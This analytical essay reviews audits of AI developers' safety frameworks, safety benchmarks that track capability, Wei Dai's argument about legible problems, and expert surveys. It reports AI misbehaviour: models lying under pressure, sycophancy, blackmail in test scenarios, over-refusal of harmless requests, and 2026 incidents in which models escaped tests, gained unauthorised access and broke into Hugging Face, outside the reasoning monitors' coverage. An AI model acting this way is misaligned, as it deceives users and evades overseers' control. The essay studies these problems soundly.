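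The gap between the median company and this composite varies by area. In governance, the composite scores 75% and the median company 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers have examples to follow, but they have mostly not promised to adopt these measures. In risk analysis, the composite scores only 28% and the median company 17%, probably because nobody yet has good methods for deciding how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, or for measuring whether a safeguard keeps the risk below that level.

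Some of the lowest scores were for measures against the most severe outcomes. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger it hadn't already listed, or for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around them. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, although that promise would take only one sentence to write and would make every later audit more informative.

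To check whether a company has kept its word, an outsider needs to know what would trigger an action and what the action is. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. xAI specified a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no probability, so an observer can't tell whether it would accept a 1% chance of such an event. It also wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards are in place. Much of this text is too vague to count as a public commitment. Observers can catch a breach when a promise is specific. xAI had committed to sharing test results, and critics noticed when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

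The researchers judged only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can score well for setting a threshold that is far too high. The results also hint that ambitious text may be easier to write when less depends on it. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five they considered the leading developers. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24%, and the researchers disclose that their own organisation helped write its framework. G42 may well be more careful as a result, but the score alone doesn't show whether it manages risk better or just received better advice on drafting.

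### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered adversarial testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

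In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of compliance, using the commitments' own wording, and collected what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. Random scoring at the same average rate would have produced agreement about half the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion and attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

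OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though only five months had passed since it signed. The average was 53%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies that join early may already differ from the rest before joining. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

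The lowest score was for protecting model weights. The average is 17% in one part of the paper and 22.9% in another, depending on whether Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets all three points or none. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero in either case, which may partly reflect sensible secrecy. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the next-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such rewards work only if people know about them. Eight companies scored zero in that category. Every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations.

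Some of the high scores mean little. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies received the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 companies received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

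Wang and colleagues find a basic fault in the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them, and only the one on public reporting obliged companies to tell the public what they had done. Some companies then claimed success by their own definitions. Meta counted its published descriptions of its models as information sharing, and Salesforce cited a reward programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports, for example six months after signing. They want the reports to explain what each company did differently because it signed, which the researchers' own scores cannot show.

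The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for independent auditors. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that President Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The 2023 commitments had neither an auditor nor an overseer. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and if the auditors report only to the companies' boards, the public will know little more than it did in 2023. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed alongside companies whose main business is training models, although Wang and colleagues had warned against asking the same things of companies with different roles. Auditors also need a definition of adequate monitoring before they can find that a company has broken a promise to monitor a model's alignment.

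### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The third audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than promises. Its summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from publications, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

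Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety. Reviewers noted that none of the nine had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model helped people cause serious harm.

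The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it must assume official reports are true, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. It also accepts that focusing on documented practices may undervalue a company's safety culture. It says it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A developer would therefore get little or no credit for doubling its security budget, but could expect a better grade for publishing a whistleblowing policy.

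The graders' own views also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company can therefore lose credit merely for disagreeing with that policy. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

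Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. It publishes its model weights, so its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this because anyone can study them. The objection has some merit for particular indicators, such as the one on whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Stopping them is very hard once the weights are public. But the objection explains only part of the grade. Mistral could have published the safety framework it promised in Seoul and still released its weights. Z.ai also releases models with open weights, and it scored 0.88 against Mistral's 0.33.

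### What the grades measure

Nine companies appear in at least two of the audits. In the table, the first column of scores is for the twelve frameworks.

| Company | Framework score | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
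| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

The similar rankings suggest that the marks were not arbitrary, but don't show that the higher-ranked companies are safer. Companies that are careful with their models may also document their work carefully, but a company with a large policy department would rank highly in all three audits even if its engineers were careless. The Future of Life Institute's framework indicators use the same four areas as the 65 criteria, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

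The ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on which documents graders count. Meta's framework scored one point higher than Google DeepMind's because it describes threat scenarios in more detail and makes firmer promises about monitoring models after release. Graders who also count published research and model cards put Google DeepMind well ahead.

Amazon's framework has the highest score for protecting models against theft, 74%. It describes the company's security over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. Wang and colleagues could give Amazon only one of the three points for weight security based on its publications up to 2024. The later document probably explains much of the difference. Amazon may have improved its security in between, or it may only have described what it already had, and neither score shows which.

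A low audit score is weak evidence of neglect, especially for measures that a company has good reason to keep secret. A high score is somewhat better evidence, because a company that breaks a specific promise risks embarrassment or fines. Stronger evidence would come from auditors with access to internal records. The closest thing in the Future of Life Institute's index is its comparison of whistleblowing policies with how companies have treated staff who raise concerns. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

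### Have the grades become targets?

Developers could aim for better grades. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and several involve publishing a document, such as a framework or a whistleblowing policy. The institute also keeps most indicators the same from one edition to the next, which makes it easier to track progress but also easier for developers to target the grades.

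There is little evidence that they do so. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies now complete the questionnaire after showing little interest at first. But Tegmark has an obvious stake in the index's success, and filling in a questionnaire doesn't make a model safer. xAI had answered before but did not this time.

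Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, rewards for reporting catastrophic flaws, and more testing by its own staff and by outsiders. The additional testing is a change in practice, not only in text. But Meta, like four other companies, was updating its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and the index doesn't distinguish the effect of its grades from that of the laws.

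While the researchers were applying their 65 criteria, xAI and Google DeepMind each revised their frameworks in ways that lowered their scores. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It changed this to AI that accelerates research "substantially" from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". A company trying to maximise its score on that audit would hardly have made these edits. The Future of Life Institute, however, praised an updated Google DeepMind framework for covering more kinds of danger, so a developer can gain credit from one grader for adding topics while losing points with another for making its promises vaguer.

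To find out whether grades draw effort away from less visible work, researchers would also have to track ungraded practices, as they did for American nursing homes. No outsider has comparable records of how carefully AI developers review their logs or configure their test systems.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The biggest change to the frameworks concerns their most demanding promise. Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was a clear case of tying one's hands, since the company stood to lose revenue and its position if it kept the promise, and its reputation if it didn't.

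The promise was never absolute, because Anthropic could always revise the policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could also lower the required safeguards if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without those safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

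On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry. It then describes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" for Anthropic's own plans, regular reports on the risks of its models, and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix lists the commitments that depend on competitors.

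The main argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may get equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, has also noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose rivals apply weaker safeguards. Supporters of a more flexible policy also argue that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, because assessors would be under pressure not to find danger if that finding automatically stopped their company's main project. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its revision publicly and at length.

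Critics see the change as a retreat. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the panel, said that companies had backed away from requiring suitable safety measures before releasing new systems and now planned to release them even if that was demonstrably unsafe. The institute criticizes other companies too. It says that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own.

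The argument from competition is sound for a single company, but every company can make it. If each developer will pause only when the others do, all of them can keep their word while nobody pauses. The Future of Life Institute found the same difficulty in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown. Both made it conditional on other companies in several countries stopping under verifiable terms, and neither offered to go first. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company has a "significant lead", since they can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

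It is harder to say whether version 3.0 made Anthropic's models more dangerous. If the company would have abandoned the old promise as soon as it became expensive, replacing it did not reduce safety, and observers now have a more accurate idea of what to expect. They may also get better information, because the new policy provides for outside review of the risk reports themselves, while version 2.2 called for roughly annual outside reviews only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. But if the old promise would have made managers prepare safeguards earlier to avoid a halt, dropping it removed that pressure even though no halt had taken place. Only Anthropic's internal planning records could show which account is closer to the truth.

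Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions of the text between April and July 2026, compared with three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, so observers can follow those edits, but frequent revision makes it harder to hold the company to any one version.

SB 53 may encourage developers to weaken their commitments further. A developer in California now risks a fine if it breaks a promise in its framework, which gives it a reason to write "may" instead of "will". There is no evidence that this motivated any of the revisions so far, and xAI and Google DeepMind had softened their wording before the law took effect. The EU's code of practice limits how far a company can protect itself by promising less, because signatories' frameworks must meet specified criteria.

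## Safety benchmarks and the research they reward

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers publish safety scores when they release new models, and the Future of Life Institute uses safety benchmarks in its grading. A developer can soften the wording of its safety framework, but outsiders can compare benchmark scores across companies. An investor or a journalist can quickly see which model scored higher, but judging whether the test measures anything important takes much longer.

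Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 study of safetywashing, write that a benchmark is a competition as well as a source of information, so it also affects where effort and funding go. They describe three ways research that mainly makes models more capable can gain credit as safety research. Readers may assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety. Companies under public or regulatory pressure may advertise safety scores that rise with general ability. Researchers may present their work as safety research to win grants. The study tested whether a developer could expect better safety scores just from making its models more capable. It didn't measure how often any of these three things happens, so it can't show how much effort benchmarks have redirected.

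### Comparing safety scores with general ability

Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of such things as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

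capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is a model's rescaled score on each test and *w* is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship and −100% means opposite rankings. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

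| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
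| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On every benchmark in the table, a higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. The large correlations are too strong to be due to chance, but with only 26 models, those between roughly −40% and 40% could easily be.

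In the ethics tests, more capable models scored higher on knowledge but not on behaviour. They were better at recognising wrongdoing but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues still warn against guessing from a benchmark's description whether its scores track capability. Tests that use misleading or distorted text and tests that use jailbreaks both measure resistance to hostile input, but the correlation with capability was 81.5% for ANLI, a test in the first group, and between −28% and −43% for the three jailbreak tests.

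Sometimes a safety benchmark tracks accuracy because of how it is scored. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always says 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, where lower is better, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated when it isn't. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

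### Newer models and AI agents

These correlations describe models that are now several generations old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It excluded eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely distinguished between models. Among the rest, those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same safety property. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

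BBQ, a test of social bias, is one example. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so observers may credit a developer with reducing prejudice when its model has only become better at reasoning.

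Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same property often ranked models differently. This may be because words such as "bias" cover several different things rather than because the tests are bad, but a developer can still publish whichever result is most flattering. Some safety goals also conflict. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so a developer that reports only the first score can improve it by making its model refuse too much.

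Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

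F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which is 0.69 here. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The metric also determined whether R-Judge looked like a test of capability. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A developer or a critic could therefore choose the metric that suited their argument. Small samples can also mislead. Among the first seven models, R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

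Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of those 18 models, had the safest score on AgentHarm. It may have scored well partly because it couldn't finish the harmful tasks. If so, its score would get worse as the model improved, even if its willingness to do harm stayed the same, which is the reverse of the usual worry about safetywashing.

More capable models can also behave worse. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports early signs from several that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more without any attacker. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, so a high score for recognising danger may be weak evidence of how an agent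 will act.

### Who deserves credit for a better score

A safety score that rises with capability can still reflect a real fall in risk. If a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, its users benefit whether or not the developer was trying to make it safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such scores will probably improve as models become more capable, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer's safety work caused the improvement.

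The correlation doesn't prove that capability raises safety scores either. Companies that can afford more capable models may also spend more on safety, which would produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues' results for base models help separate the two explanations. Base models haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, which is when developers do much of their safety training. TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among these models, so most of that link probably doesn't depend on safety training.

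A correlation of 81% also leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained, which leaves some room for safety work to make a difference. Suppose that, judging by earlier models, a new model's extra ability should raise its truthfulness score by six points, but the score rises by eight. The developer would have some evidence that its safety work added two of those points, but not all eight.

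A more convincing method is to compare the same model with and without a safety technique. This needs a benchmark that separates the safety property from ability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the safetywashing study, built one for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first gave a model a task that rewarded saying something false, such as writing a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find its consistent answer. A model lied if its statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, even if the neutral answer was wrong.

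Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but to lie more often under pressure (a correlation of −59.9% with honesty). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which didn't count a model as lying if it had no consistent belief or avoided the question. A small model that knows little has fewer beliefs to contradict, and a model that avoided every question would get a perfect score.

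Researchers have since used MASK to test a technique that adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes its answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the best of three methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%. The model was the same throughout, so a larger or newer model can't explain the improvement. The gains were smaller on questions about statistics, which differed more from the cases the researchers had used to develop the technique.

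A related method can test the benchmark itself. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model different personality traits and measuring how its scores change. If the safety score changes while the MMLU score stays the same, the safety benchmark probably measures something besides competence.

Comparisons on a fixed model work only if researchers keep making them. Ren and colleagues point to research on corrupted inputs, where early metrics accounted for general ability but later researchers drifted towards metrics that didn't. They therefore prefer benchmarks designed to exclude general ability, as the separate measure of calibration error does. They also want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general ability.

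Even a real gain on one benchmark may not reduce total risk. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions but also contain more knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Adding up safety scores wouldn't show which effect is larger, because a point on one test doesn't represent the same amount of harm as a point on another.

### Wei Dai's argument against solving visible problems

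Safety benchmarks might also affect when companies deploy their models. If leaders are waiting for a problem to disappear, a good score tells them they can proceed. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* presents a general argument about this, although it isn't specifically about benchmarks. Its premises are:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can understand some safety problems, which he calls legible. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while those problems seem unsolved.
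2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Other problems are illegible, meaning that they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy without solutions to them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Work on illegible problems has a much higher value if it is equally tractable. A project's value can also change while it is under way. If someone else makes the problem legible to leaders, solving it may begin to do harm as long as other illegible problems remain.

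An invented example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a hidden problem would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployment happened today, and research lowers this by two percentage points a year. A visible problem will take four years to solve, or two with extra staff. If leaders wait for the solution, the extra staff bring deployment forward from year four to year two, and the risk at deployment rises from 12% to 16%. Suppose instead that leaders will deploy in year two regardless. Without the extra staff, the visible problem would be only half solved by then and would add an independent 10% risk, so hiring them cuts the total from about 24% to 16%. With these numbers, hiring them increases risk only if leaders are more than about 68% likely to wait.

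Wei Dai's distinction between problems differs from the one between visible and less visible safety measures. Any executive can understand the problem of model weights being stolen, but outsiders can't easily see most of the work to prevent it. His argument therefore doesn't automatically favour access controls over a celebrated research team. It could even count against access controls if leaders are holding back a model until its security improves.

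### The replies

Several commenters rejected the first premise. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai replied that he could limit his argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment. His examples for most companies were an AI that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request.

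With that answer, the argument still holds but its conclusion applies to fewer cases. Leaders sometimes wait, as the restricted releases of 2026 show. But if a company would have released its model anyway, work on a visible problem makes the release safer without making it earlier. One commenter gave the example of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down because the document was poor, so improving it should reduce risk without bringing powerful AI sooner.

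Other replies questioned the sharp division between legible and illegible problems, which Wei Dai had called a simplification of a spectrum. If a problem is partly legible, trying to solve it may be a good way to help others understand it. Legibility also depends on the audience, because a risk that is obvious to safety researchers may be obscure to the executives who decide on a release. Work on such a problem is unlikely to speed up the release, because the executives weren't delaying it until the problem was solved.

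Visible problems may also be easier to solve, because researchers can only theorise about a danger until models display it and they can run experiments. The commenter who discussed Anthropic's document argued that the best time to work on an extreme risk may be just before models become dangerous enough to cause it, when it will probably also be legible. Wei Dai's comparison assumes equal tractability, and this reply suggests that the assumption will often be wrong. The commenter conceded that legible problems also attract more researchers, which reduces the value of adding another.

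Wei Dai himself raised an objection, which he attributed to the researcher Paul Christiano, that some hidden problems can't be solved until researchers have learned from visible ones. For example, training current models on human ratings of their answers may build skills that researchers will need to control much more advanced systems. Wei Dai questioned how promising current approaches to controlling those systems are, and asked whether there were still less legible problems that would be safer to work on. Another commenter worried less about earlier deployment than about a more direct harm, arguing that work on visible problems, including this kind of training, often makes the hidden ones worse.

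Research on a visible problem can also be useful without solving it. As one reader noted, if attacks on models keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results could strengthen the case for caution. MASK may be an example, because its main finding was that widely used models readily lie under pressure. A benchmark that reveals a failure gives leaders a reason to wait, but one whose scores rise automatically with capability could lead them to believe that a problem is going away on its own.

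Nobody in the discussion had data on how safety research changes release dates, so Wei Dai's argument is best read as a conditional warning. It is most likely to apply to a problem that is the last obstacle to a release, and least likely to apply to work that a company would not delay a release for and would not do on its own.

### Making hidden problems visible

Wei Dai would rather explain hidden problems to the people who decide on deployment. He considers making a problem highly legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. This also relies on his first premise. If leaders would deploy despite a problem they understood, explaining it would achieve much less, though it might persuade other researchers to work on it.

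Wei Dai's original post gave no examples of hidden problems because, he explained, readers who couldn't see why a problem mattered would dismiss it instead of recognising it as illegible. A sceptical commenter suspected that researchers neglect many such problems for good reason. Wei Dai then listed his candidates in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), including the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt human values, AI systems that manipulate people without anyone intending it, and economic changes that concentrate resources in very few hands.

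Many of these problems are philosophical. One commenter thought that most such questions could wait until someone had built a very capable AI, provided that people could still correct it. Wei Dai worries that the people correcting it may have bad values themselves. The disagreement affects what researchers should do now, because if the questions can safely wait, the visible problem of keeping an AI correctable becomes more urgent than the hidden ones.

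After compiling the list, Wei Dai wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making every item legible to the right people. He suggested that it might be more effective to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they would treat a decision based only on visible problems as very risky. Nobody would then have to explain each problem separately, but leaders would have no way to tell when they had waited long enough. A specific problem at least allows someone to propose a test. In a reply to another commenter, Wei Dai said that humanity should first stop AI development, then search patiently until it seems to have found the most important considerations, and only then go ahead.

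## Which safety work reduces the most risk

Critics of visible safety spending usually assume that the same money or staff time would prevent more harm if spent on less visible work. Expert surveys and the accidents that developers reported in 2026 offer two checks on this assumption, but neither quantifies the risk that a safety measure removes.

### The measures that experts rate highest

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited. About 41% worked at universities and 40% for non-profit organisations, but only six people (8%) worked in industry. They judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of harm covered by the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the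 ten measures they thought would work best together.

Eight measures did well on both questions. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement, across the different risks, that the measure would work. The last two columns are judgements about visibility and did not come from the survey.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
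| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | That the developer files reports | Incidents it missed or left out |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | The published assessment | Whether it changed the decision |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | The policy | How managers treat staff who speak up |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% | That it took place | How much the assessors could examine |
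| Outside audits of models before deployment | 62–87% | The auditor's name and verdict | The depth of the audit |
| Governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | Committees and job titles | Their influence |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | The limit | Whether the company could halt in time |
| Filtering of what users ask and what models answer | 51–84% | The announcement | Which uses of the model the filter covers |

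The survey doesn't support the view that visible measures are mostly for show, because observers can see that any of these measures exists once a developer announces it. Almost two thirds of the experts put outside audits among their ten. Advanced information security, which includes protecting model weights, drew mixed ratings and missed the top eight. But so did devoting a significant fraction of staff and computing power to safety, the measure closest to a compute pledge.

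The table also shows why visible work is hard to contrast with less visible work. The quality of an incident report depends on the log review behind it, because a company can't report what nobody noticed. The experts' comments support this. They compared incident reporting to the system in aviation and wanted it to include near misses. Several doubted internal risk assessments because the people who write them may have an interest in deployment. Others warned that auditors have no standard methods and that audits alone might miss complex or long-term risks.

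### What a rating is worth without outcomes

Survey respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, the developer carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare ideas, but it leaves out the main worry about visible spending. Critics of audits mostly object to the shallow audits that developers would choose for the sake of their reputation. A respondent could therefore rate audits very highly and still think most real ones are useless.

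The ratings reflect how many experts agree that a measure would reduce risk, not how much it would reduce it. If 90% of experts think one measure would reduce risk slightly, and 60% think another would reduce it enormously, the first gets the better rating. The experts also didn't have to consider cost or what a company was already doing. A developer with three outside auditors and no log review would probably gain more from its first log reviewer than from a fourth auditor, even if audits are more valuable overall.

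Most respondents also saw AI developers from the outside. Academics and non-profit staff know audits and published assessments well, but few of them have maintained a developer's access controls. The researchers note that they may be missing practical perspectives from industry, and that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The lead researcher works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. With 76 respondents, chance alone could move a figure near 70% by about ten points in either direction, so small differences in the table mean little.

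The list of measures is perhaps a bigger limitation, because the experts could rate only the measures on it. The researchers compiled it from the literature and refined it after a workshop, partly by looking for practices that some companies had already adopted. None of the 27 descriptions mentions sealing off the systems used to test models, or monitoring models that a company uses only internally. The four harms did not include loss of human control over AI. These omissions turned out to matter within two years.

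### Where the failures of 2026 lay

In July 2026, several OpenAI models reached the internet without permission during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and a fourth that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own testing. Meta has reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

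OpenAI had built a monitoring system in which AI reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the system covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. The company's technical report adds that monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

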